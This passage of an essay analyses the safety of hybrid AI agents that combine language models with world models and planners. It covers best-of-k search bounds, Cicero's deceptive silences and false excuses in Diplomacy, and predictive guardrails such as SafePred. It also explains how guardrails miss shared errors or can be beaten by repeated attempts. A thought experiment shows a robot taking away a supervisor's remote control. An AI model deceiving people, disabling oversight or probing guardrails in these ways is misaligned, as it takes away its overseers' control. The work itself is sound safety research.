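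Hybrid agents complicate the argument because they combine imitation with search. Every candidate action in WebDreamer comes from a language model trained mostly on human text, and the same model scores the predicted outcomes. Its training text presumably includes accounts of employees who split payments to avoid approval, so it could give such a plan a low score. The scoring prompt, however, covers only whether the task is complete or on track, not whether the method is acceptable.

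GATS and WorldCoder choose their actions with a conventional search algorithm, so imitation plays no part in the choice. The fourth premise applies directly to these planners, although they could do little harm in the puzzles and artificial tasks they have worked on.

### How far a small search moves behaviour

When a language model proposes the actions, there is a limit to how far selection can change its behaviour. Suppose the policy $\pi$ makes $k$ independent proposals and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. Call the resulting policy $\pi_k$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far it has moved from $\pi$:

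$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_k}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi(a)}\right] \le \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}.$$

If selection never changes the action, the divergence is zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the right-hand side is only an upper bound, although many papers had used it as the exact divergence. For example, if the policy has two options and proposes each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many proposals the agent compares. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound and derives similar ones for other measures of divergence.

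The agent can carry out an action only if at least one of the $k$ proposals contains it, so selection can multiply an action's probability by at most $k$, however badly the value function scores the options. The last column of the table shows the worst case, in which the policy proposes splitting the refund one time in 10,000 and the value function always prefers it.

| Proposals compared, $k$ | Maximum divergence | Chance of splitting the refund |
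|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.43 nats | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1.4 nats | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.6 nats | 1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 nats | 63% |

An agent that chooses among three proposals still behaves much like the language model it is built on. If that model is restrained, the agent should keep most of that restraint in each choice.

The search can still improve results a good deal. Beirami and colleagues show that the option selected from $k$ proposals can beat a single ordinary proposal up to $k/(k+1)$ of the time, as judged by the score, which is 75% for three proposals and 99% for a hundred. If a language model finds a correct proof 1% of the time, choosing from 36 attempts with a perfect checker raises this to 30%. In Byrnes's invented example, the final stage of reinforcement learning produces the same gain. But a search of this size would not help a model whose chance of success was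 $10^{-50}$.

The calculation assumes that proposals are independent, but WebDreamer prompts GPT-4o for several different actions at once. The resulting list may include actions the model would almost never choose if asked for only one. Lookahead could then make an unusual action more than $k$ times as likely as it would be with a reactive agent.

### Many steps, wide search and training

These limits apply to each choice an agent makes, so they add up over a session. With 50 steps and three proposals at each, the maximum total divergence is about 22 nats.

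Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the policy proposes each one 10% of the time. The steps might include requesting access to a system, copying a list of contacts and scheduling a message. Without search, the agent carries out the whole plan about once in ten billion attempts. If the value function always ranks the plan's next step highest, the chance rises to about two in a million if the agent samples three proposals per step, 1.4% with ten, and more than 99.9% with a hundred. Each step would look fairly normal to someone comparing the agent with a human employee, even though almost no employee would carry out the whole sequence.

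For the combination to produce dangerous goal pursuit, the value function must favour early steps that achieve nothing until later. An agent that looks only one step ahead would have little reason to prefer those steps unless they looked like progress. An agent with unreliable predictions would often fail to follow a plan through. The weak predictions of current web agents therefore provide some protection, which better world models will reduce.

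A planner can search several steps ahead while considering only a few first actions. LWM-Planner looks three steps ahead, but its plans typically all begin with one of four proposed actions, so planning can raise the probability of any given first action about fourfold at most. This limit doesn't apply to a planner that considers every available action itself instead of relying on a language model's proposals.

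Training on the results weakens the limit in another way. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned it on the best of several answers it had generated. After such training, the model more often proposes what the selection favoured, and the next round of selection starts from there. If the training copied the selected behaviour perfectly, ten rounds of choosing the best of three would have the same effect as choosing the best of $3^{10}$, or 59,049. The probability of a favoured action could rise from one in 100,000 to 45%. Real training is less exact, and the value function might not favour the same action in every round, but repeated small searches can still change the model's behaviour substantially.

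### Can human restraint survive?

Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* supports the third premise. They argue that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An AI that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person. Training pushes an advanced imitator towards behaviour that nobody can tell apart from a human's, so it would very probably do neither.

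Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary. According to one, an AI that imitates people who plan must contain a subroutine that can plan, and that subroutine might plan to take control. They reply that the subroutine's output is only a set of values in a computer's memory. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails does nothing unless something sends the emails, and the argument does not show that the imitator would connect the subroutine's output to the sending of emails. In a hybrid agent, the developers have made that connection on purpose, since the browser carries out whatever the planner selects.

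Another argument concerns an imitator that continues a story about an AI taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful imitation of one would not contain a plan that works. But an agent that can test each step in a simulation and replace the ones that fail could end up with a better plan than any author could write, if its world model were accurate about people and institutions. No predictor tested so far has shown anything close to that accuracy.

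Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitators, and say that other kinds of AI worry them because reinforcement learners choose actions to maximise reward. Their claim is also about extinction, and an agent can be dangerous while causing far less harm than that. People sometimes embezzle money or fight dismissal, and a good imitator could do the same. The paper therefore supports some trust in the language model that proposes a hybrid agent's actions, but not in the complete system.

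Several commenters on the 2026 essay expect AI to do much more planning and still keep a human-like character. One, who considered this more likely than not, thought developers could train an AI to resemble a good scientist or entrepreneur, who pursues ambitious goals but avoids doing anything very dangerous. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often reinforces those values, and the same could happen in an AI. Developers could also keep training its character as it learned.

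Another commenter pointed out that a planner maximises an internal score, which could track learned concepts such as obedience or promise-keeping. Such a score seems easier to build in a hybrid than in most planners, because a language model can apply a standard written in English. But a planner that searches widely enough will find outcomes that only appear to meet the standard. The commenter acknowledged this problem and suggested that developers will have to solve it anyway to make planning work in the real world.

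Byrnes replies that the difficulty comes with open-ended learning. If millions of AIs in a sealed simulation had to invent new sciences over thousands of years without human input, they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. Byrnes argues that this way of choosing amounts to an objective, and that the more the AIs learn from it, the more it dilutes the niceness they took from human text. In Byrnes's view, humans plan without being ruthless because evolution gave them social instincts. Byrnes thinks that developers could probably build something equivalent, but that nobody yet knows how.

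A third commenter proposed conventional software that calls language models throughout, which sounds much like an elaborate hybrid. Byrnes answered that such a system would have to keep whole new fields of knowledge in its prompts, which language models handle badly. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt that hybrids will become superintelligent, but it does little to help predict how less powerful ones will behave.

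The commenters' argument seems stronger for a hybrid with fixed weights and a handful of candidates, because nothing in it dilutes what the language model learned from people. Byrnes's argument becomes stronger the more developers train a model on the results of its own searches. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI rather than from modified language models, but his argument applies to both. He has also said he would be puzzled if an AI trained by reinforcement learning from random weights, with no human text, turned out not to be ruthless.

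### Cicero

The best-documented case of a language model joined to a strategic planner is Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory in Europe before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises.

Cicero has two main parts, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. The planner predicts what each player will do and chooses Cicero's moves. It assumes that each player $i$ picks a policy $\pi_i$ to maximise

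$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected value of the game for that player, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, and $\tau_i$ is a model of what a human would do given the board and the conversation. A large $\lambda$ keeps the prediction close to human habits, while a small one assumes that the player will do whatever pays best.

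Cicero chose its own moves by maximising $u_i + \lambda \ln \tau_i$, with a small $\lambda$ of 0.003. It would therefore prefer a move that was a hundred times less likely than another under the human model if that move was worth only 0.014 more. Imitation had much less influence here than it does when a language model proposes three actions and software picks one.

The planner also controlled what Cicero wrote, in four steps:

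1. The planner selected an intent, meaning the moves that Cicero planned to make and the moves that it wanted its partner to make.
2. The dialogue model wrote candidate messages to fit that intent.
3. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or contradicted the intent.
4. Another filter removed messages likely to make Cicero's planned move less valuable, for example by warning a victim of an attack.

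Cicero recalculated its intent whenever it sent or received a message. In 40 online games it scored 25.8% on average, more than twice its human opponents' 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

#### Was it deceptive?

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagreed after reading the game records. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than telling the truth, a definition that doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or desires. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there and, once England was convinced, told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because Cicero made the promise after planning the betrayal.

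That sequence is hard to explain as a simple change of mind, but it doesn't prove that Cicero planned the deception. Its intent may have changed between the messages, or the filters may have missed a message that contradicted the plan. In a small test, the filter for such contradictions caught only 65% of them. Cicero also reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and had no model of how a message would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

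Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a subtler pattern in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour. When Cicero planned something that another player would dislike, the dialogue model wrote honest messages about it, the value filter rejected them all, and Cicero went silent. In the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it had learned this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well, and the victim often kept cooperating.

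The most useful lesson from Cicero for hybrid agents may be that two components can together mislead people in a way that neither was designed to. The filter removed honesty that would have put Cicero at a disadvantage, and the dialogue model supplied a typical human excuse. Cicero also shows that imitation carries over human faults as well as human restraint. It once explained a ten-minute technical failure by saying that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, a lie that probably came more from imitation than from planning.

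Other evidence suggests that Cicero broke its word less often than people did. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games between Cicero and humans, and Cicero won 20. Software detected broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, compared with 1.5% of messages between humans and 1.2% of human messages to Cicero. Yet the human players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it could not detect strategic silence or the false excuses that followed.

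#### How far the case carries

Cicero is only partly a hybrid agent. Its developers gave it the rules of the game, so it could simulate the effects of any set of moves exactly, whereas a web agent has to learn what a click will do. The planner also chose the moves, and the language model only wrote the messages. However, Cicero did learn to predict the other players, and an agent would need to predict people to get around its operators.

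Meta also intended Cicero's goal, which was to win a game in which players expect betrayal, and the developers could switch Cicero off at any time. The case shows that a planner can turn a language model's honest output into misleading behaviour despite the developers' efforts, but it does not show that combining the two produces goals the developers did not intend.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without lookahead and compare the number of harmful actions. A non-exhaustive search found no such experiment.

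The closest result also comes from Diplomacy. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied agents that simulate how the game might unfold under possible agreements. Agents that were free to break agreements won almost three times as often as those that always kept them. When most of the other players retaliated against cheats, simple cheats won less often than honest agents. A cheat optimised for these conditions broke its agreements very rarely and kept a slight advantage. This fits Byrnes's claim that search produces honesty only where it benefits the agent. But the honest agents simulated outcomes too, so the experiment doesn't show whether simulating outcomes made cheating more common.

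Researchers could run the missing test with existing systems. Nguyen and colleagues have compared desktop agents with and without predictions, but they measured only task completion. A safety test would use tasks like the $500 refund, where the quickest route breaks a rule, and would vary the number of candidates and the planning horizon. If the best-of-$k$ calculation is a good guide, violations should rise only slightly with three candidates and one step of lookahead, but much faster as the search widens and the predictions improve.

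## Using predicted consequences to prevent harm

The predictions that help an agent reach its goal can also stop it from doing damage. If a world model predicts that a command will permanently delete a customer's records, software can block the command before it runs.

An explicit world model also makes an agent's safety easier to check. If the model predicts in words, a person can read what the agent expects to happen and object. Engineers can test the model alone by comparing its predictions with the recorded results of past actions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang and colleagues argue that diagnosing failures requires keeping state estimation, prediction and objectives separate. An unsafe action may come from a wrong belief about the current state, a wrong prediction or a badly chosen objective, and each needs a different repair. An engineer who treats the whole system as one policy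 can't tell which of these caused the action.

### SafePred

Guardrails are programs that supervise agents, and most of them judge whether an action looks safe when the agent proposes it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that such a guardrail would probably miss. An agent setting up a project gets the code to run by changing the computer's own version of Python. But other programs depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system.

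SafePred, which appeared in February 2026, places a world model between the agent and the computer. The world model is a prompted language model, and the system works as follows:

1. Before the task, a language model turns written safety documents into a list of rules. The list includes a general rule that every action must serve the user's task.
2. The agent proposes an action. The world model receives the action, the current screen as text, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and its most recent steps.
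3. The world model makes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen. It also makes a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, block it or cause something irreversible.
4. It lists the rules that these consequences would break, and gives reasons. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the action. The threshold is 0.7 in the published examples.
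6. If the score is higher, the agent receives a warning and a suggested alternative. It revises both its plan and its action, then tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The long-term prediction is a single judgement made from the current step, because Chen and colleagues consider multi-step rollouts unreliable on changing screens.

In one example, an agent had to write and test a script that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted that the agent would type the literal word "password" at the password prompt, and gave the action a risk score of 0.8. The software blocked the action. In the revised plan, the user would enter the password, and the agent stopped at the prompt and waited.

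#### Results on OS-Harm and WASP

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm covers desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave or encounter malicious instructions. WASP tests whether web agents obey malicious instructions planted in web pages. HarmonyGuard, the main competing method, checks actions against rules without predicting their consequences.

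| Guardrail | OS-Harm, rules followed | OS-Harm, tasks completed | WASP, rules followed | WASP, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred with Qwen3-Max | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| SafePred-8B | 94.0% | 23.0% | not reported | not reported |

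SafePred made the agent both safer and more successful, whereas the safety prompt made it safer but less useful. On OS-Harm, SafePred nearly doubled the number of tokens per task and tripled the time.

The evidence for long-term foresight is much weaker than these totals suggest. SafePred's largest safety gain came on WASP, where Chen and colleagues class every attack as a short-term risk. Only 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks involve long-term risks, such as insecure code. The agent followed the rules on 41 of these tasks without a guardrail and on all 44 with SafePred. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of the 44 tasks with SafePred, but it gives the same figure for all 100 tasks. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 (25%) with SafePred, compared with ten without a guardrail.

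In another test, the guardrails labeled individual steps in recorded WASP sessions as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, so prediction added little there.

Some of the improvement in task success probably comes from interrupting actions that are unproductive but harmless. Under SafePred's general rule, any action that doesn't serve the task counts as a risk. In one example, the agent kept reopening the same bookmark dialog, and this harmless loop also received a score of 0.8.

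To make a guardrail that needs less compute, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,400 predictions written by larger models. With the trained model, SafePred-8B, the agent's rule-following rose from 87% to 94%, and it completed one more task in 100 than it did without a guardrail. The training examples came from OS-Harm, the same benchmark used for testing, so the result is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks. Two Qwen models without this training scored 92% and 93% in the same role, which suggests that the training added very little.

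### Correcting an agent by describing the world

SafePred deals with one action at a time. An earlier paper, *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), proposed correcting the predictions behind many actions at once by having people describe the world to an agent's world model in words. If someone tells a robot's world model that the floor is slippery, the robot should handle every object in the room more carefully, because all its policies depend on the same predictions. Without a shared world model, people would have to adapt each policy separately.

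The researchers tested the idea in Messenger, a game on a 10-by-10 grid. The player must fetch a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy, and a three-sentence manual describes the other characters. The world model had to predict games in which familiar characters behaved in new ways, such as a mage that had only chased the player in training but now ran away. A standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, predicted only slightly better than a model that ignored the manual. A version with an added mechanism for matching descriptions to characters did much better. In the hardest games, 70% of the rewards and penalties it predicted were correct, compared with 15% for the model that ignored the manual.

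Zhang and colleagues then simulated an agent that shows a supervisor its imagined plan and learns from corrections before it acts. In the hardest games, agents whose world model could use the manual earned three to four times as much reward as those whose world model could not. However, the supervisor was simulated too, and the researchers acknowledge that a grid game is far simpler than the real world. Because 30% of predicted rewards and penalties were wrong, a human supervisor could also approve a plan that looks good but fails.

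Prompted language models have since made this kind of correction easy, because anyone can add a sentence about the world to a simulator's prompt. But that sentence changes only what the agent expects to happen. The robot will become more careful on a slippery floor only if it already gives a low score to outcomes with broken objects.

### Later guardrails

Several predictive guardrails followed SafePred within months. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) controls which tools an agent can see. When the agent requests a tool, a trained language model predicts the next state and classifies it as safe, critical or unsafe. A state is critical if nothing has gone wrong yet but at least one available tool could cause a catastrophic failure. SafeMCP blocks requests that it predicts will lead to unsafe states, and it hides tools that could cause irreversible harm at the next step.

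In the SafeMCP paper's example, an agent with an administrator's account turns off a firewall to keep its access. When SafeMCP hides the tool that does this, the agent configures specific ports instead. Hiding tools addresses dangerous agency more directly than SafePred does, because it limits the power an agent can gain during a task. The paper reports lower risk on three benchmarks with little loss of usefulness, although SafeMCP's training data used tools from two of them.

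*JANUS* (2026) trains one model to recognise present risks and to predict later ones from unfinished sessions. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces language-model lookahead with a small recurrent network that keeps a running estimate of risk. Each check then takes much less computation, but a supervisor cannot read the network's internal state.

### Whether the predictions cause the improvement

A guardrail might make an agent safer simply by interrupting it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using newer models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. Some agents worked without predictions, some could ask for them, and others had a guard that checked proposed actions and blocked those it predicted to be risky. The table compares agents without predictions to agents with the guard. The workflow scores run from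 0 to 100.

| Agent | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guard made all four agents safer in the workflows, though two of them completed noticeably less work. In the household tasks, only Gemini improved. The guard multiplied token use by about 6.3 in the workflows and 3.2 in the household tasks. When agents could choose whether to ask for a prediction, workflow safety rose for two models and fell for the other two.

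Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions that the guard gave the Qwen agent. Replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered the completion score by 10.5. Inverting the predictions produced the highest safety score reported for this agent, 90.1, but a completion score of only 13.7, and an agent that completes so little has few chances to break a rule.

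In another version, the guard tried each action in an isolated copy of the environment and used the real result instead of a prediction. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions. Much of the guard's benefit for this agent therefore seems to come from blocking actions and making the agent reconsider, rather than from the content of the predictions.

The predictions also missed many risks, especially at later steps. Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If five actions in 100 are dangerous, a predictor that labels every action safe is 95% accurate but misses all five. Predictions can even make an agent less careful. In one recorded session, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further.

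### Why accurate predictions can still lead to unsafe choices

Wang and colleagues point out that the score can leave out a hazard even when every prediction is right. In the refund example, it left out the approval rule. A safety limit on average loss can also permit rare disasters. Suppose a shop allows an expected loss of up to $10 per order. A plan with a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $9,000 has an expected loss of $9, so it passes. A limit on the largest possible loss could reject it. Even a correct warning is useless if it comes after the agent can no longer recover.

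#### Checkers that share the agent's mistakes

An agent and its checker, like the world models in an ensemble, can make the same mistakes if they learned from the same data, share weights or see the same faulty observation. Wang and colleagues call this a common-cause failure. For example, if a web page doesn't show that an account belongs to a different customer, neither an agent nor a checker reading that page will notice.

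Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action with probability $p$. A fraction $c$ of these proposals come from mistakes that the checker shares and never catches, and the checker misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. The probability that a harmful action gets through is

$$p\,[c + (1-c)m].$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $m = 10\%$, a checker that shares no mistakes reduces harmful actions to 0.1%. If it shares half of them, the figure is 0.55%. Halving $m$ for the other half lowers this only to 0.525%, so independence matters far more than further accuracy.

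In most of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same model acted as agent and predictor. Giving the Qwen agent a different predictor produced a similar trade-off between safety and task completion, so using a different model is not enough to solve the problem. The small network that estimates risk in Hybrid World-Model Planning is more independent, because it has its own weights and training data. People can also manipulate predictions, so a guardrail has to protect its inputs as well as predict accurately.

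### Readable predictions and hidden goals

An agent's predictions do not reveal what it is trying to achieve, even when they are clear and correct. Suppose the customer-service agent from the refund example predicts that "the customer receives $500 in five payments, and the manager gets no approval request." An agent that scores outcomes by the company's rules would reject the plan, while one that scores only customer satisfaction would carry it out. A supervisor reading the prediction could not tell the two agents apart until one acted.

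The supervisor also needs to know how the agent scores outcomes. In WebDreamer the scores are visible, but a language model produces them by interpreting a prompt, and the prompt doesn't determine how the model will score an unusual case. A separate value function has an advantage because engineers can run it on thousands of invented outcomes and compare the scores without taking any real action. This could reveal that it scores the split refund above the alternatives. However, engineers can test only the outcomes they think of, and a planner may find others that score higher.

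An agent can use foresight and a guardrail's warnings to pursue whatever goal it has. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent is not malicious, so it makes sense for SafePred to explain why it blocked an action. But an agent with an unintended goal could also learn from that explanation what SafePred can detect.

Repeated attempts are a problem even if the agent learns nothing from the warnings. If a checker blocks 90% of harmful proposals and the agent makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. Stopping the agent and calling a person after the first serious warning would avoid most of this risk, but would cause more interruptions. SafePred's results therefore support using it against mistakes and outside attacks, but they are not evidence that it could contain an agent working against its supervisors.

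### How separate the parts really are

A language model's knowledge of the world and its way of making decisions are mixed together in the same weights, although older theories of AI agents often assumed the two could be separated. When one model proposes actions, predicts their results and scores them, as in WebDreamer, engineers can test each prompt separately, but retraining the model to predict better may also change which actions it proposes and how it scores them.

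Separate weights avoid this problem, but testing each part alone can miss problems that arise only when the parts work together, as happened with Cicero. According to Wang and colleagues, an update to one part can also invalidate earlier tests of another. For example, a safety margin chosen for one world model's typical errors may be too small for its replacement.

Developers may also give up the separation between the language model and the world model to gain performance. If an agent is trained to predict internally, engineers no longer have a separate world model to test. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis* (2026) combines prediction, planning and action in a single framework for robots.

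However, a safety check does not depend on the agent's own design. SafePred supervises an ordinary GPT-4o agent that has no lookahead of its own. Developers can therefore use a world model to veto actions without giving the agent a planner that searches for the highest-scoring outcome. SafePred's warnings still give the agent some information about predicted consequences. A guardrail that only blocked actions would give it less and would probably lose some of the gain in task success, since removing the step-by-step warnings lowered completion on the long-term tasks.

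## Combining, replacing or extending language models

Dangerous agency could come from combining language models with explicit world models, from replacing language models, or from extending them with more reinforcement learning and tools.

The risk from a route depends on both how likely it is to arrive first and how dangerous its agents would be, so an unlikely route can still carry most of the risk. As an invented example, suppose language-model agents have a 70% chance of being the first AI able to take over from humanity, and a 10% chance of trying if they are. Other systems then have a 30% chance of being first. If they would have a 50% chance of trying, they contribute 15 percentage points of risk and language-model agents contribute 7. People who disagree about AI risk often confuse these two factors.

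| | Combination | Replacement | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present ability | Web, desktop and workflow tasks, with modest gains from lookahead | Robot tasks, mostly in simulations and laboratories | Long software tasks and general computer use |
| Main builders | Mostly research groups | AMI Labs and university groups | OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers |
| Source of goals | The prompt, the value function and the language model's training | A cost function that engineers design | Human text, then feedback and rewards |
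| Behaviour that bears on risk | Cicero's misleading silences | Little beyond benchmark scores | Deception in safety tests |

### LeCun's plan to replace language models

LeCun is the best-known advocate of replacing language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument that they are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence. In his view, they lack a world model.

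Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes the design he proposed, which has six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from sensors.
- **The world model** fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions.
- **The cost module** gives each state a single number, which LeCun calls the agent's discomfort.
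- **The actor** searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- **Short-term memory** holds the current and predicted states with their costs.
- **The configurator** adjusts the other modules to the task.

The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, which measures immediate problems such as damage to the robot or a broken rule, and learning can't change it. The critic is a trained network that predicts the intrinsic cost further in the future. In simplified form, the actor looks for the actions that minimise

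$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} C(\hat s_t) + V(\hat s_H),$$

where $\hat s_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps, $C$ is the intrinsic cost and $V$ is the critic's estimate of the costs after step $H$. The agent carries out the first action and plans again, as WebDreamer does.

Because every module is differentiable, the actor can search by calculating how a small change to an action would change the cost and adjusting the action accordingly. Unlike WebDreamer, it doesn't have to pick from a short list that a language model proposed, so the limit on how far a choice among $k$ proposals can move behaviour doesn't apply.

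For the world model, LeCun proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a segment of video $x$ into a code $s_x$, and another turns the next segment $y$ into a code $s_y$. A predictor learns to produce $s_y$ from $s_x$ and a variable $z$, which represents what cannot be determined from $x$, such as whether an approaching car will stop at a junction. Because the predictor works with codes, it can ignore details such as the exact positions of leaves on roadside trees.

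If training rewarded only accurate prediction, the networks could succeed by giving every video the same code. Training therefore also rewards codes that keep as much information as possible about the video, and limits how much information $z$ can carry.

LeCun proposes stacking several JEPAs to plan at different levels of detail. The top level might predict that a cook making crêpes will mix the batter and then fry it, while the bottom level predicts the movement of the cook's hands over the next fraction of a second. Each step of the high-level plan becomes a goal for the level below.

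#### What AMI Labs and its allies have built

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, a Paris company that launched in January 2026, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. It raised $1.03 billion at a pre-investment valuation of $3.5 billion, IBM reports, and works with the healthcare company Nabla. But it has shown little that outsiders could test for risk. In September 2026 its vice-president of world models, Michael Rabbat, said AMI was researching and building and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

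Research on JEPAs gives a better idea of what this route can do:

- V-JEPA 2-AC needs about 16 seconds to plan each robot action, compared with about four minutes for a planner that generates images, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). At that speed, a hundred actions would still take 27 minutes of planning.
- LeWorldModel, which LeCun wrote with researchers at Mila and Meta, has only about 15 million parameters. French Tech Journal reports that it plans 48 times faster than alternatives based on large pretrained models.
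- LeWAM, which Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, presents, learns to predict and to act at the same time. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.
- A world model by LeCun and colleagues at New York University adapts during planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026).

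These improvements are large but start from a low base, and LeWAM still fails more than half of its long tasks. None of the systems does anything close to the office and software work that language-model agents do. The NYU result may matter most for safety, because a model that changes after deployment differs from the one engineers tested.

#### Byrnes's objection to the cost module

LeCun presents this kind of system as safer than a language model. People give these systems goals, and VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* quotes him as saying that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". If so, their safety depends on the goals they are given. Responding to LeCun's 2022 position paper, Byrnes argued that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent kind or easy to control.

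Part of his objection is that ordinary goals give an agent reasons to resist interference. Take a delivery robot whose intrinsic cost is 1 for each minute until the parcel arrives, or 100 if it never does. The direct trip takes 5 minutes, but on one trip in five a supervisor stops the robot by remote control. The expected cost is

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 100 = 24.$$

If the robot takes the remote control away first, the trip lasts 8 minutes and has a cost of 8, so the actor chooses that plan, even though nobody gave the robot a goal of resisting supervisors. Safety researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because very different goals are easier to reach with more power and fewer interruptions. The engineers could add a penalty for touching the remote control, but a good planner might then look for a way to block the remote's signal.

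LeCun's paper also suggests drives that would make the agent sociable, such as enjoying praise and disliking human pain. Byrnes tried to work out how engineers might build these drives. People could label videos according to whether anyone in them is happy, in pain or praising the robot. The engineers would then train a network to predict these labels, freeze it and put it in the cost module.

Such an agent could get an excellent score by keeping people drugged and grateful. The frozen network must score situations unlike any in its training videos, and the critic must score plans unlike any the agent has tried. Both will make mistakes, and the actor's search favours the plans they overrate. The same selection effect causes model exploitation, but here the error is in the goal, so a perfect world model would not remove it. Freezing the intrinsic cost stops the goal from drifting but also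 preserves any mistake in it.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might fix these problems. LeCun has compared AI safety to the safety of turbojets, which engineers achieved through continual refinement. This comparison is reasonable for a robot that drops parcels, but much less convincing for a system that could prevent its engineers from refining it further.

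### Byrnes's forecast of a new kind of AI

Byrnes criticises LeCun's safety plan but agrees with him that language models are not the final stage of AI development. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI, with a learning algorithm closer to the brain's. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead treat language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

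Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, computers and rockets with almost the same brain design their ancestors had on the African savannah. He infers that a fairly simple learning method exists that nobody has found yet, and that enormous amounts of data, computation and engineering make up for its absence in language models.

The forecast has unusually specific parts:

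- Training a human-level system from scratch might need about one gaming graphics card, and a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022.
- Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions.
- The new AI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he offers this range with little confidence.

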